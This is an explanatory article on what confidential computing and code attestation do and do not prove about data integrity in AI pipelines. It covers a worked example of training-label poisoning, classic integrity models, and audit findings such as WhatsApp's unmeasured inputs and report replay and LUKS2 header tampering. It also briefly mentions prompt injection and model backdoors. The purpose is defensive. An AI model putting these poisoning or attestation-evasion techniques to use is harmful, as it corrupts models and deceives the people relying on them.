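# Data integrity in AI pipelines: what confidential computing and code attestation do not prove

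## What do confidential computing and attestation prove?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Encryption already protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary processor needs data unencrypted in memory to work on it, and whoever administers the machine can read or change it there. Processor makers have responded with hardware that closes off part of a machine from its operating system and even its owner. The usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020, last revised in November 2022) defines the term as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE is the closed-off area, and attestation lets an outsider check what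 has been loaded into it.

The technique appeals to AI developers because an AI pipeline involves many parties. One firm may own the data, another the model and a third the computers. Somebody collects raw material, such as web pages, hospital records or sensor logs. Somebody else removes duplicates and broken files, then labels what remains, for instance by marking which X-rays show a fracture. Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) until its outputs fit the data, and an evaluation measures how well they fit examples held back from training. Once deployed, the model takes in more data with every request, including what the user types and often documents that the surrounding software fetches from a database or the web.

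People can tamper with the data along this route. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

### Hashes and signatures

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who kept a dataset's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy matches the original bit for bit.

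A digital signature requires a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits exactly that message and that the holder of the private key made it. Authorities also sign other parties' public keys, in statements called certificates. A checker who trusts one authority can follow a chain of certificates from that authority to an unfamiliar key.

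Neither tool depends on what the file means. A poisoned dataset has a hash like any other, and its author can sign it.

### The trusted execution environment

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the basic cycle in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). Data is encrypted in the machine's main memory. The processor decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, operates on it in isolation from everything else on the machine, and encrypts the result on its way back to memory. Intel's SGX does this for a single process. Newer designs (AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA) do it for a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run unmodified. Large AI models also need accelerator chips, so weights and user data have to travel between the main processor and the accelerator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper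 by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, discusses extending the protected boundary to cover accelerators.

The Consortium asks a TEE for a level of assurance on three properties:

- data confidentiality: no unauthorised party can read the data that the TEE is processing;
- data integrity: no unauthorised party can change that data, add to it or delete any of it "while it is in use within the TEE";
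- code integrity: no unauthorised party can tamper in any of these ways with the code that the TEE is running.

Unauthorised entities include other applications, the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware.

In confidential computing, "data integrity" covers data only "while it is in use within the TEE", so the guarantee starts when the data enters and stops when it leaves. *In-use integrity* is a better name, because "data integrity" can be misread to mean that the data is sound. Inside the TEE, a laboratory value that a clerk mistyped last year has in-use integrity, and so does a file that an intruder rewrote on disk an hour before the program loaded it.

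Together, the three properties give assurance that the chosen program did the computing, but that program will still compute a wrong answer if it receives wrong figures. The Consortium's wording can obscure this limit. Its paper claims that the properties give assurance that the computations are "actually the correct computations", and that one can therefore trust the results. The same paper concedes that a trusted platform module, a simpler chip that protects keys, cannot by itself guarantee that the data presented to it is correct. It does not say this about TEEs, but nothing in the three properties gives a TEE that ability either.

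These assurances also hold only against certain attackers. The Consortium aims to ensure that breaking into a running TEE is not "economically or logically viable" for whoever owns or operates the machine. Its threat model includes attacks by host software, attacks on the attestation protocol, attacks on the cryptography, and basic physical attacks such as pulling data from chilled memory chips or listening on the wires between components. It excludes long, invasive attacks on the chip itself, sabotage during chip manufacture, and attacks that only shut the service down. Vendors differ on rollback and replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds old data back in. The scheme also assumes that nobody can exploit side channels, such as timing or power use, that leak what the processor is doing.

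ANSSI is harsher, noting that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets and that researchers have regularly bypassed the protections in the ten years since they appeared. It considers the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and recommends it as an extra layer of defence with a provider the customer already trusts, or on dedicated hardware. The Consortium's stated goal is compatible with this, since it is only to raise the attacker's costs. Still, a customer whose likely adversary owns the data centre should rely on ANSSI's assessment.

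### An attested computation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model on a rented cloud server without ever letting the cloud company see the patient records the model reads. Before the program runs, a developer builds it into a loadable image and computes the image's hash. The hospital keeps that hash as the expected value.

The cloud company's host software then copies the image into memory and hands it to the TEE. Nobody has to trust the host at this point, because the hardware hashes the code and configuration it received. This hash is the *measurement*. If the host slipped in a different program, the measurement would be different.

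Next the hospital sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once. The hardware assembles a report containing the nonce, the measurement and details of the processor and its firmware, and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. This signed report is the *attestation*. The processor's manufacturer has certified the key, so the hospital can trace the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. With Intel's TDX, the processor first protects the report with a keyed checksum that can be verified only on the same machine. A dedicated SGX enclave then checks the report and issues a signed version that outsiders can verify.

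The hospital, acting as *verifier*, makes its checks:

1. The signature is valid and leads back to the manufacturer.
2. The nonce is the one it sent, so nobody is replaying an old report.
3. The measurement equals the expected value.
4. The firmware is recent enough, and the TEE is not in debug mode, which would let an operator watch it run.

A separate service often does this work. *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, splits the job between a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a "relying party", which acts on the result. Garcia-Tobin and Knight, in *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, expect reporting and checking to take a few milliseconds. If a check fails, the parties can stop before they expose any data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*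 (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote system was launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE, but that evidence is only as strong as the TEE's implementation and the vendor's attestation service.

The hospital releases nothing until the attestation has been checked. Its records are encrypted on ordinary storage, and a key server it controls holds the decryption key. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attestation also includes a fresh public key from inside the TEE. The server encrypts the decryption key to that public key, so only this TEE can decrypt it. ANSSI treats the link between attestation and key release as essential. The host can read the program image, so the image cannot contain secrets, and a key server that skipped the check might give the key to an altered program. Once the program has the key, it decrypts the records, the model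 runs, and the answer returns over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

In this exchange, the hospital checks the machine before releasing the records, but nobody checks the records. Attestation was developed to address concerns about whether a machine can be trusted with data. One of the motivating cases in RFC 9334 is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a computer in an unknown state.

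### Binding inputs and outputs to the report

The basic report identifies code and hardware, and it has a field where the program can add its own data. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) use this field to produce what they call verifiable property cards for models. The program inside the TEE puts hashes of the model, the input and the output in the field, and the hardware signs them along with the measurement. They describe the added overhead as negligible when a program already runs in a TEE.

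The hardware signs whatever the program writes in the extra field, without checking it. The verifier has to identify the program from its measurement, and someone has to have studied that program and confirmed that it writes only hashes of files it really processed. Without that second step, a signed hash doesn't show that the program processed the file.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses three signed statements to bind a model and its inputs to an output. The first records the hash of the model's weights. The second records the hash of each party's private input before the computation begins. The third refers to the first two and links them and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to the output. The inputs stay private because the statements contain only their hashes, and each party can confirm that the model used exactly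 the file that party committed to.

The measurement can also include a dataset's hash. Gramine, a tool for running ordinary applications in SGX, lets developers list "trusted files", whose hashes become part of the program's measurement when it is built. It also permits "allowed files", which the program may open without an integrity check. One entry in a configuration file can therefore determine whether an attestation covers a particular data file.

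Either way, the verifier learns that this output came from the file with this hash. Duddu and colleagues do not claim that this shows where the file came from. For provenance, they rely on certificates from outside bodies, and they list those bodies as a second root of trust alongside the hardware manufacturer.

### Loaded, undisturbed, and what the users wanted

The common claim that attestation proves "the right code ran" combines three statements: that specific code was loaded, that it ran without interference, and that it does what its users want. The support for these statements differs greatly.

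Attestation provides its most direct evidence about what was loaded, but the measurement may cover less than a customer supposes. The Confidential Computing Consortium's maturity model, *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (May 2026), sorts deployments by how advanced they are. At Level 1, an organisation moves its existing virtual machines onto TEE hardware and checks no attestations. The hardware protects memory, but no other system verifies that the protection is switched on, and the Consortium says this does not meet its definition of confidential computing. At Level 2, a key server requires an attestation before it releases anything. The measurement covers the virtual machine's image but not the applications that start inside it later, so many machines doing different work can have the same measurement, and an administrator who logs in remotely can make unmeasured changes. The measurement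 covers the application itself only at Level 3, which uses a stripped-down machine with remote logins disabled. The Consortium wants organisations to treat Level 3 as the baseline.

According to ANSSI, the hardware measures the memory pages present at launch, but software can add more pages afterwards without changing the measurement. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud provider let customers audit the complete chain for a confidential virtual machine, partly because providers insert their own start-up firmware. Customers could build such a chain on bare-metal servers with expert help.

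The claim that a program runs without interference concerns what happens after launch. Within the threat model, the TEE's isolation supports this claim for interference from the host, but the claim has little support when the problem starts inside the TEE. If a malformed input exploits a bug in the program, the attacker's instructions run within the protected area, and the 2026 maturity model states that a successful exploit after launch "will not be detectable by attestation". Requesting fresh reports shortens the period that attestation leaves uncovered but doesn't eliminate it, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a machine's state can change immediately after it has produced its evidence.

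Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing evidence in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. They note that existing schemes, including those that sign input and output hashes, attest a static snapshot, so they do not detect an attacker who replaces the model's weights after the program has hashed them. Their system, EVOLVE, rewrites the AI program so that its memory writes (apart from those to the program's own stack) and its indirect function calls pass through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor keeps a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first unauthorised access, and it includes the flag in the signed report with the input and output hashes. On Intel TDX, this multiplied the average time per request by 1.07 for a decision tree and by 2.13 for a small neural network. Neither resembles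 a large language model spread over several accelerators, so the overhead for current systems remains unknown.

A hash identifies a program but does not show that the program does what its users want. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues imagine a chatbot to which people confide health and money worries. A user who trusts nobody could in principle download the source code, review every line, compile it and compare the hash with the attested one. They argue that this cannot work in general, because reviewers miss serious flaws for years and cloud services often change weekly. They propose a public ledger that records every version of the code and that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, so that an auditor can trace misbehaviour to whoever signed the release. The ledger deters bad code and helps to assign blame afterwards, but it does not show that today's version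 is good. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) similarly concludes that attestation alone gives users too little evidence unless they build and install the entire software stack themselves on hardware that is correct and open to review. ANSSI adds that a TEE will not protect a guest application that has weak passwords or a database query open to injection.

All three statements can be true even if nobody has examined the data. Suppose every party has reviewed a training program and agreed that it should train on whatever file it receives. The hardware measures the program properly, nobody disturbs the run, and the program is the one its users wanted. If the file contains poisoned examples, the program produces a poisoned model with a valid attestation that ties it to the file's hash. The Consortium recommends its third level for "clean rooms", where competing firms pool records to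 detect fraud or train a model together, with cryptographic assurance that nobody can carry the data away. Each firm can check that its rivals will not get its records, but the attestation gives it no reason to trust the records they supply.

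## What does it mean for input data to be intact, genuine, correct and safe?

Three hospitals, A, B and C, want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. None has enough scans alone, so they pool 1,048,576, each with a label ("pneumonia" or "clear") that a radiologist chose. They don't want to show one another their patients' scans, and none owns enough computers to train the model, so they encrypt the scans and send them to a cloud provider, which trains the model inside a TEE. All three hospitals have reviewed the training program, and they check its attestation before they release their keys. Afterwards they deploy the model as part of an assistant for doctors, which also looks up clinical guidelines that a medical society publishes.

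Before a hospital can trust the resulting model, it also needs to know several things about the scans the other two hospitals sent.

### Six claims about data

Each of these claims can fail while the other five hold:

- **Unchanged since a known moment.** The bits are the same as when somebody recorded them. Suppose hospital A records a hash of its scans, and a week later its archive software re-saves them in a newer lossless format. Every pixel and label survives, but the hash no longer matches.
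- **From the named source.** The party named as the origin really produced the data. Hospital B buys a few hundred scans from a private clinic and uploads them as its own. The scans are real and the labels are right, but anyone who wants to know which machine took them, or whether the patients consented, will ask the wrong hospital.
- **Complete.** Nothing is missing that belongs in the set. A network fault drops 300 of hospital C's scans, chosen by chance, and a wrong setting stops the software from sending them again. Every scan that does arrive is in order.
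- **Current.** The data is the latest version that applies. The medical society issues a new guideline that adds a cheaper drug, equally good, and the assistant keeps reading the old edition. The old text is a full and authentic copy, and it accurately reports what the society used to advise.
- **Correct.** The record agrees with the fact it reports. A tired radiologist marks one case of pneumonia as clear. One slip among a million scans would hardly change the model, but that label is wrong.
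- **Safe.** Nothing in the data would make a model behave harmfully if it learned from the data or read it. Hospital A's IT department files a security bulletin among the guidelines. The bulletin quotes, accurately, an example of prompt injection, which is text that attackers write so that a model obeys it as an instruction. The assistant may obey the quotation.

*Input integrity* consists of the claims about change, source, completeness and currency. Correctness and safety are separate, because a file can satisfy all the integrity claims and still be wrong or dangerous.

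Each of the six properties means little until someone specifies a further detail. "Unchanged" needs a starting time, and "complete" needs a list of what should be there. Correctness depends on the labelling rules. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the properties of a labelled dataset depend on the version of the instructions, who did the labelling and how disagreements were settled. If a faint shadow counts as pneumonia under hospital A's rules but as clear under hospital B's, both hospitals can follow their rules and still supply contradictory labels. Safety also depends on the model that receives the data, so the security bulletin is harmless to one that only reads X-rays.

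Training data can also be correct but unsafe. Suppose hospital A scans its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. Every label is correct, but the model may learn to rely on the mark and miss pneumonia in patients whose images lack it.

These failures are often unintentional. Cesarano and Monperrus describe data suppliers who change their cleaning procedures, and fields whose meaning changes when a source system moves to new software. Such changes reach the dataset unnoticed unless the collection software records the state of the source at the time. They also point out that changing a routing rule or retry setting can alter what a training set contains, even when the sources and training code stay the same.

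### Flipping some labels

Now suppose that a technician at hospital B has taken a bribe. On the night before the upload, the technician changes 2,048 labels in the hospital's database from "pneumonia" to "clear". In the morning the hospital exports the data, computes its hash, signs the hash and uploads everything as planned. These checks still pass:

- The cloud provider's copy has the hash that hospital B computed.
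- Hospital B's signature is valid, since hospital B did sign this file.
- The pool contains 1,048,576 scans, and each has a label.
- The export is from that morning, so it is the latest version.
- Every image opens, and every label is one of the two permitted words.
- The attestation is signed, fresh and traceable to the manufacturer, and the measurement equals the expected value.
- A signed statement correctly links the hash of the dataset to the finished model.

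If the hospital had hashed the labels when the radiologists signed them off, the hash would have exposed the technician's changes. A hash taken at upload only shows whether the data has changed since then, and the technician had already altered it.

Without that earlier hash, somebody has to look at the scans again. The technician altered one label in every 512, so a random sample of 1,500 scans has about a 95% chance of containing at least one altered label. It is harder to recognise that the change was deliberate. If radiologists mislabel 2% of scans by mistake, the same sample will contain about 30 honest errors and three deliberate ones. The second reader would find many wrong labels and might conclude that hospital B's error rate is no higher than other hospitals'.

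### Biba: keep low-integrity data out of high-integrity data

Computer security researchers were working on this problem in the 1970s. In military systems of the time, a program could read information only at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it, which kept secrets from moving to a lower level. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force to address how to keep information valid, which these rules did not address.

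Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level. A file's level depends on how much damage somebody could do by sabotaging it, and a program's level depends largely on how far one trusts its user. The best-known version of the model, the strict integrity policy, reverses the secrecy rules. Write *L* for the integrity level. A program *p* may read a file *f* only if *L(f)* ≥ *L(p)*, and may write to a file *g* only if *L(g)* ≤ *L(p)*. Whenever a program reads *f* and writes *g*, therefore,

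*L(g)* ≤ *L(p)* ≤ *L(f)*.

The same inequality holds at every later step, so information never reaches a file with a higher level than the file it started in, however many programs pass it along. If the hospitals rate their own scans "high" and scans from the open web "low", a high-level training program may not read the web scans.

That is a severe restriction, and Biba offered looser alternatives. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the worst file it has read. An assistant that opened an unknown web page would lose the right to update patient records, and Biba conceded that a program could recover only by starting afresh. The *ring* policy keeps levels fixed and allows all reading but still forbids writes to higher levels, so each program must validate what it reads. Biba also described a version that blocks nothing but keeps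 a "corruption level" for each file, which records the lowest level of information that could have influenced it. Such a label would be useful for a training set assembled from many places.

Biba knew that an attacker can subvert a program without touching it, for example by supplying it with false data. He compared indirect attacks to hiding poison in a person's food. Yet the strict policy would allow the flipped labels, because the technician has permission to edit high-level files and the altered labels keep their high rating. Biba stated that the guarantee holds only to the extent that people have assigned the levels properly. He also argued that someone trusted to keep information secret was unlikely to sabotage it, and that rating people separately for secrecy and integrity was impractical. The technician, who has never leaked a patient's name but took a bribe to flip labels, is a counterexample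 to the first claim.

Biba's definition of integrity has another limit that also applies to attestation. Under his definition, a system has integrity if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is any good. Someone outside the system must decide beforehand that it behaves properly, as the hospitals do when they review the training program.

### Clark and Wilson: check the records against the world

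Businesses needed more than this, because a company's accounts have to match its actual money and stock. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model based on bookkeeping practice. It attracted enough interest for a workshop that October. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the model's rules and the participants' criticisms.

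Clark and Wilson divide data into *constrained* items, which the organisation trusts, and *unconstrained* items, which it has not yet checked. Users may change constrained data only through approved programs called *transformation procedures*. Somebody must certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. For example, a bookkeeping program keeps the books balanced by entering every payment twice. The system logs every operation and separates duties, so that whoever orders goods cannot also confirm delivery and authorise payment.

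Under a separate rule, a transformation procedure that receives unchecked input (an unconstrained item) must either validate it and turn it into a constrained item, or reject it. The training program in the hospital example trains on whatever scans arrive, so it would fail certification under this rule unless another procedure had checked the scans first.

All this preserves validity only if the data was valid to begin with, so Clark and Wilson also require *integrity verification procedures*. Wilson's working group at the workshop split these into tests of whether the data is consistent with itself and tests of whether it matches the real world. For a warehouse, that means balancing the inventory records and then counting what is in the storeroom bins. Another group, on auditing, observed that data becomes more doubtful the longer it goes unverified, and suggested stamping each item with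 the date of its last check.

The workshop recognised that the two parts can conflict, since a system can be in balance even when an error has occurred. After the technician's visit, for example, the hospital's database has one permitted label for every scan and no contradictions.

Clark and Wilson's rules would still have made the technician's job harder. They would have forbidden editing the database directly. Using an approved correction form would have left a log entry, and separation of duties would have required a second person to approve the change. But the rules take a lot of work to apply. The workshop's group on assurance doubted that the argument from one valid state to the next was sound for anything but toy systems, partly because certified procedures might not behave properly in combination. That worry is much greater for AI software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical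 set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, and found that it depends on 11,508 packages and comes to roughly 392 million lines of code, which is too much for anyone to certify by reading.

### What attestation contributes to this scheme

In Clark and Wilson's model, attestation is evidence about the transformation procedure. The hospitals certify the training program by reviewing it. The measurement then lets them confirm that the TEE loaded the version they reviewed, whereas an auditor in 1987 would have had to rely on the computer operator's word.

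Confidential computing can also help with verification. The hospitals could write a program that counts the scans, looks for duplicates and rejects unknown labels, then run it in a TEE and attest it. Each hospital would have good evidence that the others' data had gone through those checks, without seeing the data. This covers the part of verification that a program can do from the records alone.

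To find out whether a patient had pneumonia, someone must read the scan again or find out what happened to the patient. An attested program could compare the hospital's labels with a second radiologist's, but the second set is also input. Someone could have altered it, or the second radiologist could have copied the first. However many attested comparisons the hospitals add, they still rely on a person who looked at a scan or a patient and honestly reported what they saw.

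The check is also best done before training, when a radiologist can still compare the flipped labels with the images. After training, the labels' effect is spread across the model's weights. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one can work out the behaviour of artefacts such as scripts by reading them, but cannot infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters.

### Secret data can be wrong, and public data can be sound

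Data's confidentiality is independent of its correctness. The two are easy to confuse because confidential computing offers confidentiality and in-use integrity together.

Biba's example of integrity without confidentiality was a database of transport routes between American states. Many harmless programs need to read it, and military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so everyone should be able to read it but nobody should be able to tamper with it. No single secrecy level can express both requirements, which is why MITRE proposed separate integrity levels. Similarly, a medical society wants every doctor to read its clinical guidelines, and a signature lets any reader detect a forged edition.

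Data can also have confidentiality without integrity. Some ciphers encrypt by combining each bit of the data with one bit of a secret stream. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted file, the same bit flips when the owner decrypts it. If a label is a single bit at a known position, the attacker can change "pneumonia" to "clear" without having the key or seeing a scan. Modern systems normally attach a keyed checksum that catches this. But a checksum on the upload would not catch the technician at hospital B, who changed the labels before encryption, and the TEE would then keep the false labels secret.

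Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, gives a reason why integrity is harder than confidentiality to enforce through access control. Denying a program access to a secret is enough to stop it from leaking that secret, but a program can introduce bad data without having read anything. Some trust in whoever supplies the data is therefore unavoidable.

### "AI integrity" as a property of the whole system

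*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "integrity" much more broadly. It defines its subject as ensuring that AI systems are free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their behaviour. The definition includes the model's weights, its training data, and the infrastructure for training and running it. The paper is written for the US government and discusses attacks by foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents. Some of these attacks would degrade a model (*sabotage*), and others would make it serve the attacker (*subversion*), for instance through a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

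The definition's breadth is reasonable for that purpose. An intelligence service that wants a compromised model doesn't care whether it gets one by poisoning the data or by replacing the weights, and a government that guarded only one route would invite attacks on the other. The bribed technician's label flipping clearly counts as an integrity attack under this definition.

The definition is less helpful for deciding what a particular safeguard covers, because it requires that somebody modified something. It therefore excludes the radiologist's honest mistake and the old guideline. The most awkward case is the poisoning of public data, which Banerjee and Aarne themselves treat as a main danger. An attacker who puts poisoned text on their own website has changed nothing that belongs to the AI developer. The developer's crawler copies the page exactly and records its true address, so the page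 can pass every test of input integrity and still be unsafe.

In practice, Banerjee and Aarne recommend different defences for different attacks. They recommend checksums and signed copies of the model at each stage of development to protect against an attacker who swaps the weights for a poisoned set. They recommend filters against poisoned data, along with records of the training data and its sources. A checksum would detect the swapped weights, but not the problems with the poisoned web page, the outdated guideline or hospital B's labels.

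## How can a valid attestation accompany a wrong result?

The technician at hospital B changed the labels before they reached the cloud. The result can also be wrong when all three hospitals supply accurate scans and labels and the TEE loads exactly the training program they reviewed. The program still reads configuration files, disks, hardware descriptions and replies from the operating system, many of which the cloud provider's machine supplies. If the measurement omits one of these inputs, whoever controls the machine can change it and alter the result while the attestation stays valid.

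### Unmeasured inputs in WhatsApp's AI service

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. To have an AI model summarise a chat, a user has to send it the plain text, and Meta runs the model in TEEs so that even its engineers cannot see the text. Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for ways around this protection. Six consultants worked on the audit in February 2025, with full access to source code, documentation and running machines. Trail of Bits' summary of the audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

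Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. Their concern was flaws that a determined insider could exploit. They focused mainly on privacy, but the same flaws threaten integrity, because code that can read every message inside the TEE can also alter the summary that comes back.

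Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes several high-severity issues, including one with environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The system loaded these variables from a configuration file after the hardware took the measurement, and some of them can make a program load extra code. An insider could have added code that copied every message to another server, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and checks specifically for dangerous ones. The file is still not included in the measurement, so this fix depends on Meta's developers having anticipated the harmful settings.

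The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a device that did not exist, and the operating system inside the TEE would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta wrote its own bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, to verify signatures on the tables. Any tampering now changes the measurement.

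Another flaw was in how WhatsApp checked the version of AMD's firmware. Researchers have published ways to extract keys from old versions, so WhatsApp checked that the version was recent. But it took the version number from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could write any number. WhatsApp now compares the number with AMD's signed certificate for that processor, which the firmware cannot forge.

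The reports also contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker could replay them. Someone who broke into one TEE could have saved its report and connection keys, then used both on a fake server anywhere. Phones would have sent their messages to that server and accepted whatever it returned. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from the phone, new for every connection, to each report. Trail of Bits recommends tying the report to a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

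Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It deliberately left eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Two of the eight high-severity issues were only partly resolved. Hess and colleagues name five that Meta fixed, so those two must be among the remaining three:

- phones accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD processor, including ones that Meta did not own;
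- outsiders could not rebuild the system's software images from public source code to check them;
- the language-model servers did not verify the attestation of their Nvidia GPUs.

According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, since revised), the virtual machine now checks the GPU's attestation at start-up and shuts down if the check fails.

Trail of Bits thinks negative testing (deliberately giving components malicious input or making them misbehave) could have caught many of these flaws. It regards the flaws as gaps in one implementation rather than faults in the idea of a TEE, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

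### Encrypted disks that the host can alter

A TEE protects memory, but a program that keeps data between runs has to store it on a disk, which the host controls. Linux systems commonly encrypt such disks with LUKS2, a format designed for ordinary PCs and servers. A laptop thief may try to read the disk but rarely alters it and returns it, whereas a malicious host can alter a disk at any time, even while the virtual machine is using it.

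Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) disclosed flaws in eight confidential computing systems that relied on LUKS2. A LUKS2 disk begins with an unauthenticated header that records which cipher protects the data. LUKS2 permits a "null" cipher, which returns the data unchanged. Somebody with write access to the disk could alter the header so that the virtual machine treated an unencrypted disk as encrypted. They could then read whatever the program stored there and choose what it later read from the disk.

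INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356*, the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw in one of these systems, describes a virtual machine that treated a disk as confidential if it opened with the expected key. But when a null cipher protects the stored key, any password opens the disk, so opening it doesn't show that the disk is confidential.

The maintainers of cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens these disks, warned that LUKS was never intended to provide integrity in this setting. Within days they released a partial fix. It rejects null ciphers for the stored key but still accepts them for the data, which the maintainers consider important for compatibility with older disks. The affected projects therefore had to check the header themselves. Trail of Bits advises them to copy the header into protected memory first, so that nobody can swap it between the check and its use. It prefers a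 keyed checksum of the whole header, which two projects adopted. Five others check that the header's fields have safe values, and the eighth had not yet put the feature into production. Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws.

Even with a sound header, tampering with the data can go undetected, because Linux disk encryption has no integrity check by default (Red Hat, 2026). The usual cipher keeps each block of data the same size, which leaves no room for a checksum. An attacker without the key can't choose what an altered block will decrypt to, but can make it decrypt to garbage, and the software won't report an error. If the block belongs to a file of model weights, the model will run with random numbers in place of those weights. Cryptsetup offers encryption with an integrity check, but the feature is still experimental and can slow the disk considerably.

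Even with checksums on the encrypted disk, the host can restore old data. Suppose hospital A corrects 500 labels on Tuesday, and the host then restores Monday's encrypted blocks and their checksums. Everything decrypts and every checksum matches, because the hospital's own software wrote them. With the default cipher, an attacker can restore pieces as small as 16 bytes. Red Hat currently knows of no good remedy in Linux. A newly started virtual machine has no record of what the disk previously held, so it has to get one from somewhere the host cannot roll back. For instance, the hospital's key server could store the hash of the latest version.

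### False replies from the operating system

Programs constantly request file contents, memory, the time and other things from the operating system. In designs like SGX, which protect a single process, the operating system is outside the TEE and may be under an attacker's control. The operating system cannot read or alter the program's memory, but the program has to act on the replies it receives. Security researchers call attacks through these replies *Iago attacks*, after the character in *Othello* who ruins his commander with false reports.

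For example, the operating system might signal the end of the file when the training program has read only two-thirds of hospital C's scans. The program trains on those scans and finishes normally, and the attestation is accurate. The operating system can also make the program overwrite its own data by answering a request for memory with an address that is already in use instead of an unused one.

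The defence is to check every reply, either in the program or in a layer of software around it. That layer can confirm that an area of memory is free, or that a file has the expected length and hash. The time is harder to check from inside the virtual machine. Meta's service has to reject expired software, so it measures elapsed time with an AMD counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. According to Meta, the virtual machine sets its clock at start-up from an authenticated time server and then relies on the counter.

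When a TEE contains a whole virtual machine, the operating system is inside the TEE, so the measurement can cover it. The false replies then come from the hypervisor, as they could with WhatsApp's ACPI tables. Programmers have spent decades protecting hosts from malicious virtual machines, but Trail of Bits observes that very few Linux tools protect a virtual machine from a malicious host.

### Attesting every input

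Checking replies one at a time requires a developer to foresee each kind of false reply. At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, proposed recording everything that enters the program and letting the user compare the record with what should have entered. The record is a chain of hashes. Write *H* for the hash function, *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th input and *E*₀ for a fixed starting value. Each input updates the record:

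*E*ᵢ = *H*(*E*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*x*ᵢ)).

The user computes the same chain from the inputs she sent. If the host altered, dropped, added or reordered any of them, her final value will differ from the one in the report.

The recorder has to survive an attack on the program it monitors. On AMD hardware, Huang and colleagues run it at a higher privilege level than the program and give the virtual machine's operating system the lowest level. The recorder copies each input to an area that the operating system cannot reach, hashes it, and only then passes it to the program. A malicious input therefore enters the chain before it can do damage, and a hijacked program cannot erase it. The operating system's replies take the same route, so the design also defends against Iago attacks. The program halts if it receives an unsupported type of reply.

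In training two small image-recognition networks, this added between 0.44% and 5.89% to the running time. For a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, on a different TEE, it added 0.47%. These experiments ran on ordinary processors. A GPU would finish the arithmetic much sooner, so hashing would take a larger share of the time. The AMD version takes 1.51 milliseconds to hash four kilobytes. At that rate, hashing the hospitals' 1,048,576 scans once would take nearly five days if each scan were one megabyte. Huang and colleagues call hashing the main bottleneck and suggest doing it in parallel, using special hardware, or hashing only a random sample, which would miss some manipulated inputs.

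The method works only if the verifier knows every input. This suits training on a public dataset, or a single user who checks her own requests, but hospital A can't recompute a chain that includes hospital B's secret scans. The user also needs the operating system's replies to reproduce the chain. A matching chain shows only that the expected inputs arrived. If the user forwards a stranger's file that exploits a bug in the program, the chain will still match. Huang and colleagues class bugs triggered by legitimate inputs as a reliability problem rather than a security problem, which seems too generous when the user did not write the file.

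### Corruption after launch

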